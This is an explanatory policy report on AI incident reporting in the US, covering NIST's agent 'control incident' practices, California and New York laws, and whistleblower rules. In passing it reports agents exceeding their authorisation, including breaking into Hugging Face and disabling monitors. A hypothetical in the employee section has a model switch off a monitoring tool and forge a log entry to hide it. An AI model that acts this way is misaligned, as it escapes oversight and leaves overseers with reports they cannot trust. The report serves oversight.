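On 16 October, the federal standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or evaluate AI agents. It did so together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two definitions at the centre of the document:

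- In a "control incident", one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight.
- In a "control near-miss", no such incident occurs, but there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An incident can count even if nobody outside the company was harmed. The visa applications would probably count, and so could an agent that disabled a monitor inside the laboratory. This definition is much broader than those in the state laws. It is also typical of voluntary systems, which can ask for near misses because they do not punish anyone for failing to report one.

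The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If someone hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. The task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards.

The agencies ask a developer to notify anyone whose system its agent compromised and to make any reports the law requires. After that, the developer may share information about the incident or near miss with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The report should explain which systems the agent got into, what it did without permission, and why. To make that possible, the practices include preserving the model's weights and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

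All ten practices, as the National Law Review describes them, tell developers what to do. None requires NIST or the NSA to acknowledge a report, investigate it or publish what they learned, and none gives outsiders their own reporting channel. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the document for addressing organisations that train or evaluate agents, when many of the affected organisations do neither. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair. A victim may get a notice from the developer, but the practices offer it little guidance on what to do next.

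#### What is still missing

Federal officials have since set dates for several other parts of their AI policy. Companies that signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gave no date for incident reporting. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines, and that the task force is not a regulator.

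According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions. NIST also plans to study what AI incident reports should contain. This could make voluntary reports easier to compare, though it would not require anyone to submit them.

### What goes unreported

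Nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches a database or an authority. Evidence from other fields suggests that the share depends heavily on who has to report and what they risk.

The estimated 91% reporting rate for aircraft collisions with wildlife is about as high as such rates get. Bird strikes are easy to recognise and rarely embarrassing, and at least ten smaller reporting systems back up the main one. Even with these advantages, about one collision in eleven goes unrecorded. In American health care, CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

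Mandatory reporting helps but does not solve the problem. One study found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption to avoid reporting serious thefts they knew about, even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

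AI developers have been slow to disclose some recent incidents with their agents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that disclosures often came weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the incident. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. A Mitiga executive counted more than 80 from company reports and other documented cases. The gap may partly reflect different ways of counting, so it is weak evidence of how much the companies left out.

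### Why report counts are not accident rates

It is tempting to read a rising number of reports as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose people ask a chatbot about medicines 10 million times in a year, and one conversation in 100,000 leads to an injury. That makes 100 injuries. If people report 5% of them, the regulator receives 5 reports. The next year the developer halves the risk to one in 200,000, but the chatbot becomes popular and people ask 40 million questions. There are now 200 injuries. News coverage has also made people more willing to report, so 10% of the injuries lead to a report and the regulator receives 20. Reports have quadrupled, and each conversation is half as dangerous as before. (The figures are invented.)

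The regulator could calculate the risk if it knew the number of uses and the share of injuries reported, but it usually knows neither. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined self-driving cars because better data exist for them. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report their collisions and record the miles driven. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news stories, listed only 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. It listed none in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days.

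Abraham and colleagues warn that news coverage leaves out minor events and gives too much weight to prominent ones. One of them, Sean McGregor, started the AI Incident Database, so the criticism does not come from a rival.

They tried to correct the numbers for delay, media attention and use. Miles driven are a good measure of car use, but for deepfakes they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk. They propose that panels of experts use the data to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", as public health officials do with epidemics.

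A phase is less precise than a rate, but it could still help an authority decide whether to watch a problem or impose rules. There is demand for such judgements. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian article described the post as a study.

Likewise, the two million aviation reports reflect how willing pilots are to report, so they cannot by themselves measure how dangerous flying is.

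### The case for a hybrid

CSET argues that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fail on their own, and that the United States should use all three. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others, and the public would have an easily accessible channel. One authority would set minimum requirements for the data, and agencies could then adapt them to their fields. CSET calls this a "federated" framework.

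The argument for voluntary reporting is strongest where nobody sees the whole event. Pesticides, for example, can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the food months later, so American reporting on them involves workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. Harm from a general-purpose AI model can spread at least as widely. Regulators would learn what is in the developer's logs from its compulsory report, and what happened to the patient from a hospital's voluntary one.

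A system that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting needs rules on what information the two parts can share. If a company's voluntary report can become evidence in a penalty case, the company will treat it as a mandatory report and write as little as possible. However, strict separation could leave enforcement staff unaware of a danger that other officials in the same government already know about. The FDA handles both kinds of report, while the aviation system keeps them separate. The better arrangement for AI may depend on who is reporting, because a patient can safely write to an enforcement agency, but an engineer describing her own mistake needs more protection.

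The UK has considered a smaller start. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of a reporting system a gap in the country's plans for AI regulation. It made three proposals to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

- The government should report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending its existing standard for publishing information about algorithms.
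- The department should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are.
- It should build the staff and systems to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

None of these would have required a new duty on companies. It is unclear how far the department has acted on them. When Wei and Heim listed the jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in November 2025, they named China, the EU, California and South Korea, but not the UK.

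### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour is a promise that someone who reports in good faith will escape some or all penalties. In September 2026, GovAI recommended a pilot safe harbour for AI developers. It wants reports to be early and candid. Hoefer explains that this is difficult because a useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a prosecutor or an injured customer's lawyer would want the same information.

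A firm with a 5% chance of paying a $1 million fine for not reporting an incident faces an expected fine of $50,000, so reporting saves it money only if the report costs less than that. A government can raise the fine, improve its chance of finding out, or make reporting cheaper. If a report would cost the firm $200,000, of which $160,000 is the likely penalty for the failure it reveals, a promise to waive that penalty lowers the cost to $40,000 and the firm reports.

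The objection to immunity is that it can shield negligence. A developer might learn that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about blood thinners, file a frank report and leave the product on sale. If the report protected it from all consequences, the developer could file instead of fixing the fault. Secrecy would make this worse. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

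Aviation is a weaker precedent for AI incident reporting than it seems. Its immunity protects individuals, and a pilot who files a report was usually on the aircraft, so she has a strong reason to fly safely whether or not the FAA can suspend her. An AI developer is not physically hurt when its system harms a patient, so without fines and lawsuits it loses much of its financial reason to be careful.

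A narrower promise could avoid most of this. The government could waive penalties for near misses but not for injuries, exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, withdraw the protection if the company does not correct the fault, and leave injured people free to sue. The FAA's immunity has some of these limits, since it excludes deliberate violations and accidents. But each limit makes the promise less attractive, and companies are most afraid to report the serious cases it would not cover.

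The Trump administration moved towards liability relief in November 2026. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the White House task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Other accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, wrote that the relief was for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and CNA described talks about protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks. Protecting the victim of an attack carries much less risk of excusing negligence than protecting the developer whose agent carried it out, though a bank with careless security could benefit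 too.

If GovAI's trial goes ahead, the number of reports will be a poor measure of its success, because the promise should make companies report more even if the safety of their products doesn't change. A better test would be whether the reports describe failures that officials did not already know about, and whether the companies then fixed them.

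## Reports from the public in California and New York

Members of the public face no fine for the failures they report, so they don't need a safe harbour. But they have to find the right office and explain an event they saw only from the outside. Suppose the daughter of the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin only wants the state to know what the chatbot told her father, without accusing the company of breaking the law.

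### Filing with Cal OES

The Cal OES website links to California's reporting portal from the section for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which deals mainly with attacks on computer networks. Someone who has never heard of SB 53 has little reason to look there, because most Californians know Cal OES for its work on wildfires and earthquakes.

The daughter can supply three of the four items that SB 53 requires the form to include. She knows the date, though she has to choose between the day of the advice and the day her father began to bleed. She can write a short, plain description, especially if he kept the conversation. She can also say that the incident did not involve the developer's internal use of a model, because her father used a publicly available product.

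Some outsiders would be unable to answer the question about internal use. According to Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on a research model that OpenAI had never released. A Hugging Face engineer who saw only the traffic on her own servers would have struggled to work that out.

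The remaining item is the hardest. The form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and each of the four types in the legal definition depends on facts that an outsider usually lacks:

| Type of incident | What an outsider might see | What she would usually need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights, leading to death or injury | An injury, or a copy of the model circulating online | Whether anyone took or changed the weights, and whether that led to the injury |
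| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Deaths, injuries or damage on a very large scale | How much the model contributed |
| Loss of control, leading to death or injury | An injury and some of the agent's actions | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions |
| A model deceiving its developer | Usually nothing | The logs, and whether the deception took place in a test designed to provoke it |

Her father's bleeding is a bodily injury, but the chatbot only answered a question badly. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the chatbot. The National Law Review advises companies that an inaccurate answer does not automatically qualify under New York's definition, which has the same four types. If she is honest, the daughter must either leave the reasons blank or argue for a broader reading of the law than its text supports.

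Even the victim of a much larger disaster could find the item difficult. Suppose 60 people fall ill after an attacker uses a chatbot's instructions to make a poison. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. To explain why the event qualifies, a survivor would have to know what instructions the chatbot gave and whether similar ones were publicly available, for example in a chemistry textbook. She would also have to know that the chatbot's model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and developers often do not disclose that figure.

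Legal specialists have trouble with the definition too. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered whether the Hugging Face break-in triggered mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and found the answer "far from clear", even with published investigations to draw on. California officials have since said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold.

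The daughter can still file a report. SB 53 does not require members of the public to provide proof, nor does it require Cal OES to reject a form with a weak answer. But officials may choose which public reports to review, and they can easily pass over one that does not explain why it matters.

A bill before Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a simpler definition, which drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four types of incident. Any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control would count, according to the text on the website of Representative Lori Trahan's office. A researcher who found stolen weights for sale online could then easily explain why the event qualified. She would still struggle to show that an agent was out of control, since that depends on its instructions. The bill would also override state law in three areas, according to *Congress Moves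 at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Filing with DIGIT

New York's public channel, with the same four items, opens on 1 January 2027. The state opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026 for large developers, which must register by 1 January. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reported that the portal required a login. The post also quoted the Department of Financial Services as saying that "once in effect, members of the public can report critical safety incidents". It is unclear whether the public will use the same portal or a separate form.

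New York may be less strict about the reasons a report must give. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and a local radio station's report, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), both describe the channel as open to reports of "suspected" incidents, though the statute does not use that word. If DIGIT accepts suspicions, a member of the public could describe what she saw and leave officials to decide whether it meets the definition.

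New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California's law has no such limit. A chatbot with customers in New York should easily meet New York's requirement. A model that runs only inside a laboratory in San Francisco might not, and an outsider is unlikely to know where it runs. California's SB 53 does not require the person reporting to live in the state, so a New Yorker can already file there.

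DIGIT is a new office and will start small. Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act and first full-time hire, was appointed in September 2026. WRFA reported that Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would follow within months. Infobae reported that a new state research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. If the centre's researchers also helped read incident reports, they could judge whether an outsider's account was technically plausible.

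### What the offices do with a report

New York copied California's rule that the state office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Like Cal OES, DIGIT has no deadline and no duty to reply. Neither state's reporting rules let an official who reads the daughter's report demand the developer's logs to find out which version of the chatbot her father used.

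Either office can pass a report to someone with stronger powers. California's officials must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's officials may weigh the same risks but aren't required to, and they may send a report to any other government body.

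An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 in which the Attorney General would have run the reporting system. In a later analysis, the job belongs to the emergency services office. Companies may report more freely to an office that cannot sue them. The change is a loss for outsiders, though, because only the Attorney General can go to court, and their reports now reach the Attorney General only if someone forwards them.

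#### Secrecy

California and New York both exempt reports filed under their AI incident reporting rules from their public records laws, whoever files them. A journalist therefore cannot use a records request to read a report from a member of the public, but the rules don't stop the person who filed it from publishing it.

Secrecy protects sensitive information, such as her father's medical history in her report, or details about stolen weights that could show other thieves where to look. But it also hides what the office does. CalMatters (2025), a news outlet that covers California politics, observed that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. If Cal OES received 500 reports from the public and opened none, nobody outside the government could find out by requesting the reports.

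The annual summaries fill only part of this gap, because they leave out incidents that the office has not reviewed. New York's start in January 2028, a year after California's. The summaries may also cover very few incidents, since the definition is narrow. If a state reviews only one incident in a year, it will be hard to describe it in "anonymized and aggregated" form without revealing the company, so the summary may give little more than the count.

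DIGIT has more discretion over its report, which must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. It could state how many public reports it received and how many its staff read. The law only requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, so officials would have to choose to publish it, although WRFA calls it "an annual public report".

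### Sharing reports among states

If three Californians and four New Yorkers reported the same strange behaviour by an AI agent, each state's office would see only a few odd reports and might miss the pattern. Narayan, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, which makes the proposal more realistic. Its main attraction is that New York would not need to pass a new law.

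New York's statute lets officials share reports with "other governmental entities," a phrase broad enough to include another state's officials. It is less certain that California can share its reports with New York. California's list of permitted recipients names the federal government but not other states, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so reports might pass only from New York to California.

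A shared report also might not stay confidential. New York's exemption applies to its own public records law and cannot bind another state. California's covers reports that people submit to Cal OES under SB 53, which may not include a copy sent from New York. The states could agree to keep shared reports confidential, but a court might not accept their agreement as a reason to refuse a records request. Summaries without names or technical details would do less harm if disclosed, and would still be enough to show that seven people in two states had described the same behaviour.

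### Sorting good reports from bad

Any channel open to everyone will attract misdirected, false, and mass-produced reports, and each kind needs a different response.

#### Reports that go to the wrong place

New York City has had trouble directing complaints about AI to the right department. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The State Comptroller judged that enforcement "ineffective" in an audit of 2 December 2025, according to Braidwood (2026), the chief executive of the compliance company GLACIS. The audit found that 311, the city's general information line, misrouted 75% of calls about these tools.

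Misrouting frustrates callers, and it can also lead a department that relies on complaints to assume that employers are behaving well because few complaints arrive. The city's officials could only have discovered the error by checking what happened to the calls, for example by making some themselves.

Online portals like California's have no operator to direct reports, so the person reporting has to choose the right agency. The daughter's report should go to the FDA's MedWatch or a consumer protection agency. Cal OES staff could email her to say so, but they don't have to. It is also unclear whether they may forward the report, since the power to pass on reports covers "reports of critical safety incidents" and hers does not describe one. The public records exemption has similar wording, so her report may be less protected from disclosure than a correctly filed one.

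A narrow definition makes misfiling more likely. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a summary of the pair's memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticises New York for deciding which models to cover by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in 2026 that AI models small enough to run on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If the model behind such a worm were below the computing threshold, the worm's victims would have no critical safety incident to report in either state.

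Matias and Zhang also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents involving them. Reports from users and victims matter more for these models than for a chatbot whose developer keeps the logs. California encourages frontier developers to voluntarily report incidents involving less powerful models, but it has not invited the public to do the same.

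#### False reports

Some people will have a motive to lie. A company could invent an incident to harm a competitor, and an investor could invent one to profit from a fall in a company's share price. Neither state's reporting rules set a penalty for a false report by a member of the public, although other laws against deceiving officials may apply.

Secrecy makes it less tempting to file a false report, because a report that stays in a government file does little for a competitor and an anonymised summary will not name the company. But the accused company may never learn of the accusation, and so have no chance to correct it. Matias and Zhang recommend strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in AI incident reporting. A public form could include one question asking whether the person filing the report works for, competes with or has invested in the company. People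 could still lie in their answer, but that would be easier to prove than a false account of what a chatbot did.

#### Reports produced in bulk

Mass filing is an old problem for American agencies. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on its internet rules were fake. One college student had used software to submit more than 7 million of them.

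AI agents make this easier because they can write a different story each time. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of which could browse the web or control a computer. Such an agent can probably fill in a four-item form.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a large volume of reports affects an office. Suppose Cal OES receives 1,000 reports from the public in a year, and 10 of them describe real critical safety incidents. A quick first screening passes 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, 5% of the others, which leaves 9 real reports and about 50 others. Staff have time to look closely at 100 reports a year, so they examine all 59 and find the 9 real incidents among them.

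The next year somebody's agents submit a further 20,000 false reports. The same screening still passes 9 real reports, but it now also passes about 1,050 others. If staff pick 100 of these 1,059 at random, they can expect to find

100 × 9 ÷ 1,059 ≈ 0.85

real incidents, or fewer than one. The staff are no less careful than before, and the screening is just as accurate.

A better form might solve this, though working harder would not. The portal could ask for something an official can check, such as a link to the conversation, a server log or the name of the hospital. It could also limit how many reports come from one source and ask the sender to confirm an email address. Each of these measures would also put off some honest people, such as a patient who wants to remain anonymous or an employee who is afraid to attach a log.

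It is safer for staff to group similar reports into one case, record how many there are and check a few than to delete them for looking alike. If a popular chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to thousands of people, their honest reports would look alike too. Staff could also read a small random sample of the reports that the screening rejected, to estimate how many real incidents it misses.

It also would not make sense to reject every report that an AI system helped to write. The daughter might ask a chatbot to help her explain why the event qualifies, since she finds that part of the form hardest. The chatbot could easily produce a paragraph that sounds like a lawyer wrote it but is wrong. Officials can no longer treat fluent writing as a sign that somebody was careful with the facts, so they have to give more weight to evidence than to style.

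For now, the main protection both offices have against too many reports is that the law says they "may" review those from the public, so they can legally leave them unread. This helps them keep up with reports from developers, but it disadvantages everyone else who filed.

### Complaints to an attorney general or the FTC

A person who believes that a company broke the law can skip the incident portals and complain to an enforcement agency. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a September 2026 alert in which the state's Attorney General urged people who work at AI companies to report such practices. The alert was aimed mainly at employees, but it also invited reports from others with information about possible violations. The office's secure portal accepts anonymous complaints, which go directly to the official who can sue and don't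 depend on DIGIT to forward them.

The complaint does not have to concern a critical safety incident. IRMI explains that the New York Attorney General can also seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework. Outsiders can spot some of these failures much more easily than a critical safety incident, because they can check whether a company has published its framework, and compare what it promised with what it later announced, without seeing any logs. The RAISE Act also leaves other laws in place, so the Attorney General could treat dangerous medical advice as a consumer protection matter even though the report would be of no use to DIGIT.

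The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, takes reports from anyone through its website. It adds them to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. It also looks for patterns that might justify an investigation, but does not resolve individual cases.

Advocacy groups also send the FTC formal complaints with legal arguments. In November 2019, for example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, a company whose software assessed job applicants from recorded video interviews. EPIC argued that the assessments were unproven and unfair, and that HireVue misled people when it denied using facial recognition. The FTC did not announce a case, but in January 2021 HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because its research had found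 that the analysis no longer added much.

EPIC's complaint may have had little to do with that decision, because HireVue was also facing other criticism. But the complaint was public, so the employers paying for the software could read it. A report to Cal OES or DIGIT puts no such pressure on a company unless the person who wrote it also makes it public.

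## Reports from employees and safety teams

A developer's staff can read logs that the public never sees, but they also risk much more by reporting what they find. They can lose their jobs, their shares in the company and their chances of working elsewhere in a small industry.

Suppose a safety researcher works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. She sees in the logs from the company's internal use of an unreleased model that the model switched off a monitoring tool and then wrote a false entry to hide this. Nobody was testing it for deception at the time. She thinks this is a critical safety incident, of the only type that doesn't require an injury. Her manager calls it a software fault. Three weeks later, the 15-day reporting deadline has passed, and she has heard nothing about a report to Cal OES. She can't check whether the company filed one, because the state keeps those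 reports confidential.

### The internal channel

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can raise concerns anonymously. They need only believe in good faith that their information indicates either that the company has broken the Act's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

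The company must give an employee who reported anonymously monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to write to her without knowing her name, such as an online inbox. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the disclosure. Even if her manager dismisses her concern, the directors should see it within about three months.

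The Act doesn't specify who must run the process, so the legal department that decided against filing could run it. The company also doesn't have to tell the state what it found. Smaller frontier developers don't need such a process.

Directors and executives can also ignore warnings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

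### California's Attorney General

If the company does nothing, the researcher can go to the state. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher clearly qualifies, and an engineer who guards the model's weights probably does too, but a recruiter who overhears the same story does not.

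Many people at an AI company are neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to self-improving AI, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Someone in that job would be a covered employee only if the work included managing risk. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

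A covered employee has this protection only if she tells one of the following:

- the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

To be protected, an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the Act for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. That is a fair criticism of the rule on dangers, but an employee who reports a violation, such as the company's failure to report a critical safety incident on time, doesn't have to show any danger.

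An employee's belief about an incident only has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. However, each official statement that an event falls outside the definition makes it harder to reasonably believe that a similar event meets it. Since California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the definition, an employee who reported a comparable break-in next month would have to explain why she thought it met the threshold.

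The Act doesn't require the Attorney General to reply to her, or even to read what she sent.

#### The gap at Cal OES

SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports, is not on the list. This looks like an oversight, because another part of the Act lets Cal OES pass on "reports from covered employees" to other officials. The researcher could use the same form as any member of the public, but the Act's own ban on retaliation would not cover her for doing so.

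California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects any employee, whatever her job, who tells a government agency about something she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law. SB 53 states that it does not limit section 1102.5, and it forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. The two laws combine like this:

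| What she reports | To whom | SB 53, if she is a covered employee | Section 1102.5, for any employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority or her manager | Protected | Protected |
| A violation of SB 53 | Cal OES | Not protected | Protected |
| A catastrophic danger, but no broken law | Attorney General, federal authority or her manager | Protected | Not protected |
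| A catastrophic danger, but no broken law | Cal OES | Not protected | Not protected |
| Either | A journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

If the researcher writes to Cal OES, she should say that she believes the company broke the law by not filing a report, because she may have no protection if she only describes a worrying event. She is better off writing to the Attorney General, who can also sue the company over the missing report.

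#### If the company retaliates

If a company dismisses an employee a month after her report and blames missed deadlines, she must first show in court that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 also lets a dismissed covered employee ask for a temporary order against the company immediately. She must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. The Act does not list back pay or damages, but it preserves her other remedies under state law.

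These rules on proof matter because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 would make the company prove more, but it probably would not apply to her case, because concerns about a consumer product are unlikely to involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act.

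### New York and other states

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The original bill included some, but lawmakers removed them before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Employees in New York must instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53. It applies to every private employer, and since the 2021 amendments it has also covered independent contractors and former employees (Bloomberg Law, *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, 2021). The worker must reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Previously, workers had to show an actual violation (Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021). The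 danger does not have to threaten more than 50 people, so section 740 could protect a contractor who reported that a chatbot was giving harmful medical advice, while a covered employee in California could not rely on SB 53 for the same report.

Workers in New York normally have to raise a problem with their employer before reporting it to a public body such as DIGIT. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including when a worker reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it, or that telling the supervisor would lead to evidence being destroyed. The researcher's manager already knows about the false log entry, so the researcher would probably fit an exception if she worked in New York.

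A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. According to the law firm Sanford Heisler, a court can award punitive damages, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and future lost pay instead of reinstatement. A $10,000 penalty is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the punitive damages are the stronger deterrent.

Connecticut has also passed a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

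### Federal authorities

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and protections for private workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. If the researcher had evidence that her company misled its shareholders about safety, she might qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose whistleblower programme also pays rewards. A model that hides its actions from its developer doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. If she told a federal agency about it, her protection would come from California law.

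A bill to change this, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, has been before Congress since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

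A worker who won her case under the federal AI whistleblower bill could get her job back with double back pay, according to *S. 1792*, a summary by the bill-tracking site Legisletter. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that workers would have six years to file a claim, though the bill offers no rewards. The bill would also void clauses that force workers into private arbitration, where disputes stay out of public view.

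The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July the Senate refused to open debate on its version of the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the Democrats' opposition to the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. In late September, Grassley tried unsuccessfully to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block.

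A bipartisan House draft in June included similar protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, and its sponsors later split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers, as Baker Botts notes. Few people in this debate seem to oppose protecting AI employees, but many oppose overriding state AI laws, which the larger packages would also do.

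### The EU's Whistleblower Tool

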